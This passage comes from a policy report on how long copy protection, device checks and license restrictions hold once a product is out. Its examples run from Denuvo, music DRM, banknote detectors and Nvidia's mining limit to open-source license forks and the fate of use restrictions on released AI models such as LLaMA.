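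He then compared games that pirates cracked at different times. This comparison works only if the timing is close to random. If pirates always attacked the most promising games first, it would mix the effect of a crack with the effect of popularity. Volckmann found that price, ratings and genre did not predict how quickly a crack appeared, which supports the assumption. An unmeasured factor, such as excitement on piracy forums, could still have affected both cracking and sales.

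After a crack appeared, a game earned about 19% less each week than an uncracked game. The total loss depended on how much of its revenue the game had already earned. For example, if a game's sales fall by 20% every week and its copy protection holds for *t* weeks, 0.8ᵗ of its total revenue is still to come, and the crack costs the publisher 19% of that.

| Weeks before a crack | Revenue still to come | Share of total revenue lost |
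|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 19% |
| 4 | 41% | 7.8% |
| 8 | 17% | 3.2% |
| 12 | 7% | 1.3% |

The rate of decline in this example is invented, but the pattern fits Volckmann's results. He estimated that a very early crack cost about 20% of total revenue, and that a crack after twelve weeks cost almost nothing. According to TechSpot, Denuvo protected an average of 15% of a game's total revenue.

All 86 games in the study had Denuvo, so the study can't show how many people refused to buy a game because of it. Many players dislike Denuvo and blame it for slowing their computers. According to heise's *Games*, Volckmann concluded that publishers had little reason to keep it beyond three months. Some publishers already remove it after launch, partly because they pay for it by subscription. *Denuvo sues voices38 over 26 alleged game cracks* (McNally, 2026) describes publishers dropping it after a couple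 of months, whereas KitGuru puts the usual delay at around a year.

Copy protection that eventually fails can therefore be worth paying for if most of the value comes early, as it does with game sales. The same is true of protections against some AI risks. If a new model can find flaws in widely used software, delaying attackers' access to it by three months gives the software's makers time to fix the flaws. Delaying the release of a tool for fake nude pictures by three months does much less good, because the pictures harm their victims just as much afterward.

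### Cracks on the day of release

Volckmann's data end in 2022, and Denuvo has since had a year in which it worked much less well. In early 2026, pirates found a new type of bypass that let them play protected games on the day of release. The bypass required people to turn off security features in Windows, and McNally reports that some thought the risk was too great. Copy protection can therefore still discourage some people after it has been broken, if the bypass is unpleasant to use.

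An anonymous cracker called voices38 also released conventional cracks, which carried no such requirement. In September, Denuvo sued voices38 in California over 26 games. Van der Sar notes in *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker ‘voices38’ for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM* that Denuvo owns no copyright in the games and so can't sue for infringement. Denuvo relied instead on the anti-circumvention rule, which lets anyone harmed by a bypass sue. This was apparently its first case against a cracker in a US court.

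The court let Denuvo demand records from Discord, Reddit and the company that runs Steam, but none of these demands produced a name. The Discord account had been deleted, Reddit refused to hand anything over, and the seven Steam accounts had different billing names and connections to several countries. Van der Sar reports in *Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker ‘voices38’, Eyes Private Tracker and Crypto* that by late November Denuvo was asking for 90 more days and voices38 was still releasing cracks. Denuvo's legal claim is as clear as the one Neo4j won against a consultant with a registered company and customers, but Denuvo has not identified anyone to serve.

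### Music sales after the locks came off

Record labels also used DRM when they began selling songs online. A song bought from Apple's iTunes store in 2003 played on the buyer's own devices but was hard to move to other people's computers. EMI dropped DRM from its whole catalogue in 2007, and the other three major labels, Sony, Universal and Warner, didn't fully do so until 2009.

*Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail* (Zhang, 2014) used this gap to measure the effect of the locks. The study covered 5,864 albums by 634 artists and compared the change in sales of EMI's albums with the change for similar albums from the other labels. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes trends that affected the whole industry, such as the growth of iTunes. Zhang also checked that EMI's sales were not already moving differently from the other labels' sales before 2007.

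Digital sales rose by 10% after EMI removed the copy protection. The gain came from less popular albums, whose sales rose by 30%, while sales of the best sellers did not rise. Zhang's explanation is that people discover obscure music when friends share it, but already know whether they like a hit.

EMI's unlocked songs also had better sound quality at first, which could have raised sales on its own. To test this, Zhang looked at artists such as Al Green, who had recorded for both EMI and another label. If people were discovering these artists through shared EMI songs, they should also have bought more of their albums from the other label, though nothing about those albums had changed. Sales of the less popular of these albums rose, which supports the discovery explanation.

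The two studies are consistent. Denuvo prevented piracy of new games for a while, but copy protection on music downloads couldn't, because the same songs were sold on CDs that almost anyone could copy. The protection still inconvenienced paying customers. Most open-weight developers are also more like Zhang's obscure musicians than like a studio with a hit. They want people to find their model and build on it, so a restriction that slows sharing may hurt them more than it would hurt a famous laboratory.

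### Banknote detection in image editors and printers

DRM protects a particular work. Governments and manufacturers have also put checks into general-purpose tools to stop people from using them for certain tasks. The oldest successful example is the check against counterfeiting money in copiers and printers.

Makers of color copiers started adding banknote detectors in the 1990s. In 2002 Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, noticed that a copier refused to copy any page with a certain pattern of five small rings, which many central banks print on their notes. A group of central banks also developed detection software for personal computers. Adobe added it to Photoshop in 2003 without announcing it, and customers discovered it a few months later when the program refused to open their scans of banknotes. The banks had supplied the detector as finished code that outsiders couldn't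 read.

GIMP, the best-known open-source image editor, has no banknote detector. Its developers couldn't hide one or stop users from removing it, since anyone can read and change the source code. Someone who wants to edit a picture of a banknote can therefore avoid the check for free by using GIMP. The printer may still have its own check, in software that the manufacturer controls.

Digital counterfeiting continued. According to the US Secret Service, inkjet and laser printers produced around 60% of the fake money recovered in the country in 2013. Most of these counterfeiters presumably found equipment or software that didn't stop them. The figure doesn't show how many people tried once, saw a warning and gave up, and the check is most likely to affect those people.

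Many color laser printers also cover each page with tiny yellow dots that encode the printer's serial number and the date. The Electronic Frontier Foundation decoded one manufacturer's pattern in 2005. The dots don't stop anyone from printing, but they can help investigators trace a page. The printer adds them, so using a different image editor doesn't remove them.

Banknote detection has lasted more than twenty years partly because few people want it removed. Artists and museums sometimes complain, but most Photoshop customers never scan money. The number of banknote designs is also limited, and central banks can add marks to their notes to make detection easier. An AI filter has to recognize an enormous variety of harmful pictures that carry no such marks.

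### Nvidia's mining limit

In February 2021 Nvidia tried to stop people from mining cryptocurrency on its new RTX 3060 graphics card. Miners were buying so many graphics cards that people who wanted them for games couldn't find any. Nvidia announced that the RTX 3060 would detect the calculation used to mine Ethereum, then the most profitable currency to mine on such cards, and run it at about half speed. It offered miners a separate line of products.

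Nvidia controlled the chip, its firmware and the driver, which all checked each other. The company said this would prevent people from removing the limit. But within weeks it accidentally published a driver for developers that switched the limit off in some setups. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people had already copied it.

The company extended the limit to more cards in May 2021. Mining programs gradually recovered some of the lost speed, and one reached full speed by May 2022. Ethereum ended mining that September. The limit therefore held at least partly for about fifteen months, which covered much of the boom.

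It is less clear whether Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining helped gamers. Graphics cards stayed expensive through 2021, and prices fell in 2022 as mining became less profitable. Miners could also buy older Nvidia cards without the limit, or cards from AMD, which had said it wouldn't block any kind of work. Nvidia had more technical control than any open-source developer could have, but the people trying to bypass the limit earned money from every card they unlocked.

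### Laws requiring 3D printers to refuse gun files

California is trying to require 3D printers to check for gun designs. Since 2013, people have shared designs for guns that can be made at home without a serial number. Regulating the printers avoids part of the free-speech dispute over restricting the designs. In February 2026, the Third Circuit dismissed a challenge to New Jersey's efforts to restrict such files. It held that purely functional code isn't protected speech, but it didn't decide whether these files were purely functional.

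The California Firearm Printing Prevention Act, AB 2047, requires "firearm blocking technology" in 3D printers. According to GovBuddy's *AB 2047*, this means that a printer must not start any job until an algorithm has checked the design file for gun parts. The bill that the state Assembly passed in May 2026 would also have made it a misdemeanor for owners to disable the check. According to Tom's Hardware's *California Assembly passes 3D printer bill*, the Electronic Frontier Foundation argued that this would effectively criminalize open-source firmware, the replacement software that many hobbyists install on their printers.

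The June version of California's AB 2047 would have banned the sale of any 3D printer without technology to block firearm printing, and would have required the state's Department of Justice to write guidance on performance standards, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026). Legislators weakened the bill before passing it on August 31, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September. Morales (2026), in *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law*, reports that the law exempts existing machines and that its main requirement depends on a standard that ASTM International, an industry standards body, has not written.

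In *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, Stevenson (2026) predicts that ASTM will never publish one, because gun parts often have the same shapes as harmless objects. For example, if the algorithm allowed a model of a hand drill, designers could make their guns look like drills. In *California's new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology*, Udinmwen (2026) also warns that the technology could mistake ordinary machine parts for gun components.

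Stevenson is right that no algorithm could catch every disguised part, but a standard doesn't have to require that. A check that recognized only the most popular gun designs might still stop a careless teenager. Its value would depend on how many ordinary jobs it blocked, which no one can measure before the standard exists.

*California Mandates Safeguards Against 3D-Printed Guns* (Dbt2, 2026) links to a press release in which Everytown, a gun-control group, counts California as the second state to require such safeguards. New York, Washington and Colorado had considered similar bills by May. As of December 2026, California's main requirement had not taken effect, so there was no evidence about how well it worked.

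### Filters and watermarks in image generators

AI image generators have had built-in checks since they became widely available. When the makers of Stable Diffusion published its weights in August 2022, they also published reference code, a sample program for running the model. The program checked each picture with a filter for sexual content and replaced any that the filter flagged with a photograph of the singer Rick Astley. It also added an invisible watermark to every picture to show that Stable Diffusion had made it.

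Both checks ran as separate steps after the model had produced the picture. The weights worked without them, so people who wrote their own programs for Stable Diffusion could leave the checks out, and several popular programs did.

The filter also had faults that gave honest users a reason to remove it. Javier Rando and colleagues found in 2022 that it checked only for sexual content, not violence, and that its makers had not documented what it blocked. It also sometimes blocked harmless pictures, and a user who lost a landscape painting this way might switch to a fork.

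Face-swap programs followed a similar course. Roop, released in 2023, could put a face into a video using a single photograph, and it had a built-in check that blocked nude material. Its developer stopped updating it within months, and other programmers continued it in forks. A successor by former contributors kept a content check, but at least one fork was advertised as uncensored. The leaders of the deepfake project in Widder and colleagues' interviews had feared such versions when they decided against a filter. Nobody appears to have counted how many users moved to the uncensored versions.

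Developers can also train safeguards into a model's weights, which takes more work to undo than deleting a step from a program.

Hugging Face's Diffusers library, one of the main tools for running image models, includes Stable Diffusion's original filter but lets programmers turn it off. Turning it off triggers a warning to follow the model's license and not to show unfiltered results to the public. Programmers are more likely to read about the use restriction at this point than when they download a model. For a later version, Stable Diffusion XL, Diffusers has no equivalent filter, but it adds a watermark by default if the necessary software is installed.

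In 2025 Bram Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 50 widely used image generators and found that only 38% used adequate machine-readable watermarks. California's watermarking requirement may raise that share among companies, but a hobbyist's private fork can still omit the watermark, and ordinary editing can destroy a weak watermark.

Some developers have used the license to require checks on a model's output. Black Forest Labs, whose founders helped create Stable Diffusion, released an image-editing model in 2025 under terms that required users to filter its output or review it themselves. A company that offers the model to customers would have to keep some check, even if it rewrote all the software. But the developer would still have to enforce the license.

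### Frameworks and drivers as a point of control

Most AI developers depend on a few general tools, so a check in one of them could reach far more people than a check in a single image program. PyTorch, the framework that much of this software is built on, does not check what a model produces. It multiplies large tables of numbers, and the multiplications look much the same whether the model is making a birthday card or a fake nude. Nvidia could recognize Ethereum mining because it was one fixed calculation, but harassment has no comparable pattern for a framework to detect.

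PyTorch also has a permissive license and public source code, so if its maintainers added a content check, any company that disliked it could publish a fork without it. The maintainers have had more success with defaults that protect the user. Some model files can run hidden programs when opened, and in January 2025 PyTorch began refusing such files unless the user chose to trust them. A few developers had to adjust their code, but hardly anyone wants a model file to run hidden programs, so there is little demand for a fork that restores the old behavior.

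Nvidia's drivers offer a better place for control. The company has published part of its driver's source code since 2022, but other essential parts remain closed, and its chips run only firmware that Nvidia has signed. Since 2017, the license for its consumer graphics drivers has banned their use in data centers, except for cryptocurrency work. The license for CUDA, the software most AI programs use to run on Nvidia chips, restricts efforts to make CUDA programs run on competitors' chips.

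Both terms protect Nvidia's sales. The ban on data center use steers companies toward its more expensive chips, and the CUDA term makes it harder for them to switch away from Nvidia. Nvidia can also pressure a cloud company that ignores the license without suing, because the company would still need Nvidia's next generation of chips. Henderson and Lemley expected AI companies to enforce limits on competition before limits on harm, and Nvidia likewise puts limits on competition first in its toolchain terms.

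Several policy researchers want governments to use this control for security. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security proposed building secure modules into advanced chips. These modules could limit what a chip does unless its owner has an up-to-date license. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act. To catch smuggling, the bill as drafted would have required exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location.

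Nvidia responded that August that its chips had no kill switches and shouldn't have any. It argued that a hidden control would give hackers a target, and compared the idea to the Clipper chip, a 1993 US government plan for phone encryption that the authorities could unlock. The objection is strongest against a secret remote switch. A location check that the owner knows about is less dangerous, but it would still add code that attackers could search for flaws.

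These proposals could help officials control who has large numbers of chips and where those chips are. They wouldn't stop a person with one graphics card from making fake photographs of a neighbor, because the chip can't detect what the picture shows or whether the neighbor consented.

### Why some checks last longer than others

| Control | Who controls updates | Source code | Unchecked substitute |
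|---|---|---|---|
| Denuvo | Game publisher | Closed | None until someone cracks the game |
| Locks on music downloads | Labels and online stores | Closed | The same songs on CD |
| Banknote detection | Adobe, printer makers and central banks | Closed | Open-source editors and some printers |
| Mining limit | Nvidia | Mostly closed | Older cards and AMD cards |
| 3D-printer blocking | Printer makers | Often open | Existing and homemade printers |
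| Stable Diffusion's filter and watermark | Whoever maintains each copy | Open | Forks and other programs |

Closed source code helped Nvidia and the game publishers gain time, but it did little for the record labels, whose customers could copy a CD. Whether users have a substitute therefore seems to matter more than how strong the protection is. Banknote detection has lasted even though GIMP has always been a free substitute, because most people, unlike miners, have no reason to look for one.

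An AI content filter is weak on all these counts. The source code is usually open, an unfiltered program is quick to download, and many people want to remove the filter, some for harmless reasons. A developer can reduce this demand by blocking fewer legitimate pictures, which would leave mostly people with bad intentions looking for an unfiltered fork.

Developers who control updates still can't fix copies that people are content to keep. Stable Diffusion's developers asked users in its 2022 license to make "reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the Model". When version 2 came out that November, many users disliked its results and stayed with version 1.5, and the developers couldn't make them switch.

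Checks built into new hardware spread as old products wear out. California exempted the 3D printers people already own, but it could still reach most users as they replace their machines. A check in Nvidia's chips would spread similarly, because companies that train large models regularly need faster hardware. Model weights don't wear out, however, and a model from 2022 will run on a new graphics card without its filter.

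## Open-source forks and the controls that outlast them

A company can tighten its software license only for future versions, because it can't take back the rights it granted with earlier ones. Others may then fork the last free version and develop it without the new restriction. Several owners of widely used programs have tightened their licenses this way since 2018. These changes are natural experiments because we can compare who wrote and used each program before and after, although other things changed at the same time.

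Dawn Foster directs data science at CHAOSS, a project that measures the health of open-source communities. In *The New Dynamics of Open Source*, Foster (2024) counted about 18 projects that companies had moved from open-source to more restrictive licenses since 2018. Only five of those projects, relicensed by three companies, led to a lasting fork. So the forks described here show what can happen when people organize against a license change, but not how often they do.

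A company can change a project's license on its own only if it holds the necessary rights to everyone's code. The deepfake developers in Widder and colleagues' interviews couldn't leave the GPL without the consent of past contributors. LWN reported that HashiCorp could change its license without asking contributors because it had made them all sign an agreement giving it that power.

### Three companies that restricted their competitors

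Elastic makes Elasticsearch, a search engine that companies run on their own data. Amazon sold a hosted version to its cloud customers. In February 2021 Elastic replaced the permissive Apache 2.0 license with a choice of two restrictive ones. One forbids offering the software as a hosted service. The other, the Server Side Public License (SSPL), requires anyone who offers such a service to publish the source code of the whole system that runs it. Amazon forked the last Apache-licensed version as OpenSearch and paid for most of the work.

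HashiCorp makes Terraform, which sets up servers and networks from text files. In August 2023 the company adopted a license that barred companies from using new versions in competing products. More than 100 companies backed a manifesto asking HashiCorp to reconsider, and some of them then launched a fork, OpenTofu, under the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. Employees of Spacelift, which sells a service for managing Terraform, wrote 55% of the lines added in OpenTofu's first year.

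Redis is a database that holds data in memory so that websites can fetch it quickly. Its owner, also called Redis, said in 2018 that it would always keep the program under the permissive BSD license. In March 2024 it switched the program to the SSPL and a restrictive license of its own. Contributors from Amazon, Tencent, Huawei, Ericsson and other companies launched a fork called Valkey eight days later.

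| | Elasticsearch | Terraform | Redis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fork | OpenSearch | OpenTofu | Valkey |
| Time from license change to fork | 68 days | 15 days | 8 days |
| Owner's regular contributors, before and after | 67 → 65 | 21 → 24 | 6 → 7 |
| Outside regular contributors, before and after | 3 → 2 | 2 → 2 | 12 → 0 |
| Fork's regular contributors at first | 9 | 31 | 29 |
| Owner added an open-source license again | August 2024 | No | May 2025 |

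Foster's figures cover people who made at least ten commits (recorded changes to the code) to Elasticsearch or OpenSearch, or at least five to the other programs. Each period is a year, except that Foster had only six months of data for Valkey and for Redis after the change.

Only Redis lost many programmers. Outsiders had made 54% of its commits in the year before the license change, and every regular outside contributor stopped contributing afterward. Elastic and HashiCorp had almost no outside contributors. The forks also managed without many people who knew the code. None of OpenTofu's 31 regular contributors had worked on Terraform, although 18 of Valkey's 29 had worked on Redis.

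*Community Erosion Post License Change* (Visser, 2025) found a smaller loss at Redis, where nine of 24 contributors stopped and 13 became more active. Most of the difference is probably because Visser included Redis's own employees and anyone with even one commit in the four months before the fork. Estimates of Valkey's size vary even more. Visser counted 49 contributors in late 2025, while the Valkey project reported 346 for the year, including people who had only reported a problem or proposed a change.

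Most forks fade soon after they begin, but Valkey had not by April 2026. *Two Years of Valkey* (2026), by the analyst firm RedMonk, found that Valkey had received slightly more commits than Redis in all but two months since the fork. Amazon and Google, which support Valkey, are RedMonk customers, but anyone can check the commit records.

*The Prevalence and Impact of Licenses in Open Software Projects* (2026), a much larger study, suggests that license changes have no uniform effect on development. It covered more than 100 million projects, most of which had no license. When projects moved from a restrictive to a permissive license, activity rose in Python projects and fell in projects written in C and related languages. Elastic moved in the opposite direction, from a permissive to a restrictive license, and few of the projects studied would have had a competitor like Amazon.

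### Users who switched and owners who reversed

Commits show who develops a program but not who runs it. Foster (2026), in *Power Dynamics, Rug Pulls, and Other Corporate Impacts on OSS Sustainability*, used stars and copies on GitHub as a rough measure of use. By that measure, people kept using both the originals and the forks, but the originals lost some users, especially to OpenTofu and Valkey.

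*Valkey turns two*, from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, gives larger numbers. It reports that tens of thousands of AWS customers moved hundreds of thousands of clusters (groups of servers) to Valkey, and that Valkey was downloaded more than 100 million times in a common packaged format. The download figure doesn't measure users, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly. Amazon also charged less for hosted Valkey than for hosted Redis, so some customers may have switched because of the price rather than the license.

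Large companies seem to have moved away from Terraform more slowly. Before IBM completed its purchase of HashiCorp, the consultant Andi Mann told TechTarget that smaller technology firms were adopting OpenTofu but that there was no "tsunami" of large businesses leaving. The investment company Fidelity did switch in 2025 (Bovenizer, *Fidelity's open source drive sees Terraform ditched for OpenTofu*, 2025). IBM has owned HashiCorp since February 2025 (Chizhik, *OpenTofu vs Terraform*, 2026) and has kept the restrictive license.

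Elastic and Redis both later added the AGPL as an option, but neither went back to its original permissive license. Elastic said it had expected a fork and that its earlier license change had worked, because Amazon was now investing in its own product under a different name. Redis's chief executive made the same argument in *Redis is now available under the AGPLv3 open source license* (Trollope, 2025), but admitted the change had hurt relations with the community. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created Redis and writes as antirez, thought the SSPL had "failed to be accepted by the community."

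A company that reverses a decision has a reason to call the original decision a success. Foster cites an analysis by Rachel Stephens of RedMonk, who found no evidence that such license changes had affected the companies' financial results.

Even if Elastic and Redis are right, Amazon never stopped selling hosted search engines and databases. The new licenses made Amazon pay to develop the software it sold. That may be enough for a company that objects to a competitor profiting from its work for free, but not for a developer who wants to prevent harassment, because a harasser who keeps using an old version does the same harm.

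### Names, client programs and plug-ins

Elastic also used its trademark to put pressure on Amazon. It sued in 2019 over the word "Elasticsearch" in the name of Amazon's service, and the two companies settled in February 2022. Elastic (2022) announced that Amazon had begun removing the word from its service and project names. The old license let Amazon copy the code but gave it no right to the trademark.

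Elastic also added a check to several of its client libraries, which other programs use to connect to Elasticsearch. From version 7.14, these libraries would not connect to OpenSearch. OpenSearch (2021) responded with its own client libraries. The check inconvenienced people who had to replace a library, but they could still use the fork.

HashiCorp tried to limit access to its registry, where users normally download the plug-in Terraform needs for each cloud provider. After the license change, people noticed that the registry's terms allowed downloads only for "personal non-commercial use." OpenTofu's founders told TechTarget they believed HashiCorp had changed the terms to hinder them. They built their own registry and opened it alongside an early test version of the fork. They could do this quickly because most of the plug-ins were open source.

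### Lerna, JSON and the Hippocratic License

Elastic, HashiCorp and Redis changed their licenses to protect their sales. When programmers added ethical terms to their licenses, other programmers usually resisted before any company needed a fork.

Lerna is a tool for managing packages of JavaScript code. In August 2018 one of its developers, Jamie Kyle, changed its MIT license to bar 16 organizations that worked with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). According to Vice's *Open Source Devs Reverse Decision to Block ICE Contractors From Using Software*, the list included Microsoft, Amazon, Palantir and Johns Hopkins University. Other lead developers agreed to the change at first. But according to Meeker's *Open Source Project Closes as a Political Protest on Immigration, then Re-Opens* (2018), Eric Raymond, a founder of the Open Source Initiative, urged people to shun the project,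 and at least one contributor asked to have all his code removed.

Daniel Stockman, who had been Lerna's only active core developer for a year, restored the MIT license in less than a day. Although he wanted ICE abolished, he called the clause unenforceable and its impact "almost 100% negative" in an apology quoted in Changelog's *Lerna license change, a follow up*. He also removed Kyle from the project, citing earlier breaches of its code of conduct.

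The ban would have had little effect on those contractors anyway, because they could keep using old versions, as Kyle had acknowledged (Changelog, *Lerna alters license to ban ICE collaborators*). Kyle later published a separate license that again names barred companies. ScanCode LicenseDB, a database used to identify licenses, lists it as "Proprietary Free" (*MIT with Jamie Kyle Restrictions*), so a company that lets its engineers use only open-source code might reject code under this license even if the license doesn't name the company.

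Distributors reacted similarly to the JSON license. Douglas Crockford wrote it in 2002 by adding the "Good, not Evil" line to the MIT license. In 2009 Google decided that the clause broke the rules of its code-hosting site, and a project that used the license moved to GitHub. Debian, which distributes a version of Linux, treats the license as nonfree. The Apache Software Foundation banned the license from its projects in 2016. The developers of PHP, a programming language for websites, replaced their JSON code partly because of the clause.

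IBM's lawyers asked Crockford for an exception to the clause against evil use, and he gave IBM and its "customers, partners, and minions" permission to use JSLint, his tool for checking JavaScript, for evil. The clause caused years of work for people who meant no harm, and there is no sign that it prevented any harmful use. In 2022 the developers of the main Java library under the license put that library in the public domain.

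The Hippocratic License grew out of another dispute about ICE. In September 2019 the programmer Seth Vargo learned that Chef, a software company where he had once worked, had a contract with the agency. He had written an add-on for Chef's software, and he deleted it from the public sites that hosted it. Some customers' systems failed, and Chef restored the add-on from a copy within hours. But employees and outside programmers kept criticizing Chef, and a few days later it said it would not renew the contract. Vargo's deletion had almost no lasting technical effect, but the public argument it started helped change what Chef did.

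Coraline Ada Ehmke, a software developer, published the Hippocratic License that same month. It bans uses that violate human rights. The Open Source Initiative quickly said it was not an open-source license. Ehmke and others revised it, and a 2021 version refers to specific human rights standards and lets some victims enforce the terms. Few widely used projects have adopted it, so there have been few chances to see whether it changes anyone's behavior.

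### How Google steers Android makers

Google publishes Android's core code under a permissive license, so any phone maker can fork it. But most buyers outside China expect the Play Store, Google's app store, which is not open source. Google licenses it only for devices that pass its compatibility tests.

For years, Google also licensed the Play Store and its search app only to companies that agreed not to sell devices with versions of Android it had not approved, according to *Google Android* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on its final judgment. A manufacturer that tried a fork on one tablet therefore risked losing the Play Store on all its phones. The European Commission found that this condition had kept several large manufacturers from selling devices with Amazon's fork, Fire OS. Amazon could use Fire OS on its own tablets because it had its own app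 store.

According to PPC Land's *Google loses 4.1 billion Android fine as EU court dismisses appeal*, the Commission opened its investigation in April 2015 and fined Google €4.34 billion in 2018. In 2022 a lower EU court rejected the part of the case about payments to manufacturers for not installing rival search apps, and cut the fine to €4.125 billion. The Court of Justice dismissed Google's appeal on July 2, 2026, and upheld the finding that the agreements were liable to limit the market for unapproved Android versions and strengthen Google's dominance.

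Google stopped demanding the promise for devices sold in Europe in late 2018 and began charging for some of its apps there. No major phone brand appears to have chosen a fork in Europe since then, which suggests that the Play Store mattered more than the promise. In 2019 US trade restrictions cut Huawei's new phones off from Google's apps but not from Android's open code, and the company's sales outside China collapsed. This supports the same conclusion, though later restrictions on chips make it hard to say how much of the fall came from losing the apps.

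A small developer could impose the same conditions without breaking competition law, but it would have nothing manufacturers need as much as the Play Store. Google's terms were effective because of its market position, which also made them illegal in Europe, though the proceedings to establish that took 11 years.

### Sun's test suite and Apache Harmony

Sun Microsystems, which created the Java programming language, used certification to limit how people could use other companies' software. Anyone could write their own version of Java, but only a version that passed Sun's test suite could claim to be compatible and receive the patent rights that contributors to the specification had promised.

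In 2005 the Apache Software Foundation started Harmony, a version of Java written largely from scratch, and in August 2006 it asked Sun for the tests. Sun's license included a "field of use" restriction. For example, Apache said, if an ordinary desktop computer ran a tested copy of Harmony, people could not freely use it inside a closed cabinet, such as a shopping-mall kiosk or an airport X-ray machine. In *Open Letter to Sun Microsystems*, Magnusson (2007) complained on Apache's behalf that the restriction protected part of Sun's commercial business and broke the agreement that governed Java's development.

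According to InfoQ (2007), Sun replied that it was offering Apache the same terms as commercial companies and would provide the tests, the Java brand and technical support for free. Apache had not objected to the price, but it could not accept a limit on use because its own license lets everyone use its software for any purpose. Most of the companies on Java's governing committees took Apache's side, voting 17 to 2 in a straw poll reported by Joda (2009), but they could not force Sun to change its terms.

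Oracle bought Sun in 2010 and kept the restriction. That October IBM, Harmony's main sponsor, moved its support to OpenJDK, the open-source version of Java that Oracle led (Webster, *Java wars*, 2010). Oracle exempted versions based largely on OpenJDK from the restriction (headius, *Quick Thoughts on Oracle/Apache and the Java TCK*, 2010), so IBM could have open-source Java without the dispute. In December the committee approved the next versions of Java by 12 votes to 3, and Apache resigned from the committee (Silicon UK, *Apache Blasts Oracle As It Resigns From JCP*). Harmony's managers voted 20 to 2 to close the project in 2011, DZone reported.

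Apache was always free to publish Harmony's code, and neither Sun nor Oracle sued it. But Apache could not tell customers that Harmony was compatible with Java or that they were safe from patent claims. IBM left after years of deadlock over the tests, so we can't separate the effect of lacking certification from the effect of losing IBM.

Harmony's code had much more success in Android, which was long a major user of it, according to Wikipedia's *Apache Harmony*. Google never sought certification or called Android a version of Java, because phone buyers wanted apps and didn't care about Oracle's tests. Oracle sued Google for copying parts of Java, and the Supreme Court ruled for Google in 2021. The restriction stopped Harmony from competing for customers who wanted certified Java, but it didn't stop Google from putting the same code on billions of phones.

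### What a fork can and can't replace

All three successful forks relied on companies that would have lost money under the new terms. Maintaining a fork of a large program takes a lot of work, because someone has to fix security flaws and keep up with new features. OpenSearch had nine regular contributors in its first year and 46 by 2024, most of them Amazon employees. Copying Elasticsearch would have taken a minute, but a volunteer who disliked the SSPL couldn't have maintained the copy.

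MongoDB, a database company, doesn't fit this explanation. It adopted the SSPL in 2018, before the other three companies changed their licenses, and Amazon had the money and a reason to fork its database. But Foster found no fork. Instead, Amazon launched its own service in January 2019 that accepted MongoDB's commands. MongoDB's earlier versions were under the AGPL, so Amazon would have had to share its changes to a fork, but it could keep the code of its own service private. A restriction may fail even if nobody forks the program, because a rich competitor can write a substitute.

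Trademarks still applied after every fork, but they control only what people call the software. Elastic could make Amazon rename its service, and Neo4j won an injunction against the way its competitors advertised their fork. Such limits can make a fork lose customers who search for the familiar name. They have little effect on people who already know what they want, as Google showed by using Harmony's code without the Java name.

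Controlling access to services works best when a substitute needs many other people to cooperate. OpenTofu's developers could copy a registry of open-source plug-ins themselves, but anyone replacing the Play Store has to persuade thousands of app developers to support a store with few customers, and customers to buy phones with few apps. Control over updates was weaker in all three license disputes, because companies with their own programmers could write the updates they needed.

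Hosting sites had the least lasting control in these cases. The project that left Google's site in 2009 found another host, and Chef restored Vargo's add-on the day it was taken down.

### How far this carries over to AI models

A downloaded model needs much less upkeep than a forked database, because weights don't wear out and other people maintain the programs that load them. Someone who strips a use restriction from a model can therefore republish the file without maintaining it, so they don't need a sponsor like Amazon.

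However, models go out of date quickly as developers release better ones, and volunteers can't keep a model current the way OpenTofu's programmers kept up with Terraform. They can train it further for particular tasks, but few could afford to build a new leading model. A developer that regularly releases better models could restrict the use of each new one, and businesses that need the best performance might accept the restrictions. This would work only while competitors offered nothing as good under a permissive license. Otherwise a business could switch models, much as IBM moved from Harmony to OpenJDK.

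A model's age matters less for many harmful uses. A company selling a programming assistant will lose customers if it uses a two-year-old model, but a person making fake nude pictures of a classmate may be satisfied with one. Control over updates is therefore likely to influence businesses more than the main targets of use restrictions.

Model weights have no equivalent of the Play Store, since a model can run on a private computer without anyone's approval. A developer could create something closer to Sun's test suite by certifying versions of its model for use in hospitals, for example, and requiring certified users to follow its restrictions. Hospitals might agree because their insurers and regulators could ask for the certificate, but someone using the model to harass people would not need one.

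## What happened to use restrictions on released and hosted AI models

Developers have rarely sued anyone for breaking an AI use restriction. Most of what we know about breaches comes from journalists, a few academic studies and the developers themselves.

### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models. It gave the weights only to approved applicants, under a license that allowed only noncommercial research. On March 3 someone on the message board 4chan posted a link to the files. Hugging Face removed copies at Meta's request. On March 20 Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice about a script that downloaded the weights, and GitHub took the script down the next day.

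Meta's takedown requests removed the most convenient links to the leaked LLaMA weights, but people could still get the files through file-sharing networks. Within about a week of the leak, a programmer had published llama.cpp, which ran the smaller LLaMA models on an ordinary laptop. The requests also didn't establish that Meta owned a copyright in the weights. A hosting site that complies with a copyright notice protects itself from liability, so it has little reason to question the claim.

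The license had more influence on researchers who published under their own names. A university team that turned LLaMA into a chatbot called Vicuna at first released only the differences between its weights and Meta's, to comply with the license. Users had to add these differences to a copy of LLaMA to get a working model, which anyone with the leaked files could do as easily as an approved researcher.

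In January 2024, a customer's employee leaked an early Mistral model, and a copy appeared on Hugging Face. Mistral didn't insist on its removal. The company's chief executive confirmed the leak and jokingly suggested on the model's page that the uploader consider crediting the company.

### Llama and the Chinese military

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 to almost anyone who accepted its terms, which forbade military uses. In June 2024 six Chinese researchers published a paper about ChatBIT, a chatbot they had built on the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They had trained the model further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. The researchers came from three institutions, two of them part of the Chinese army's leading research body, according to the Ghanaian Times' *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*.

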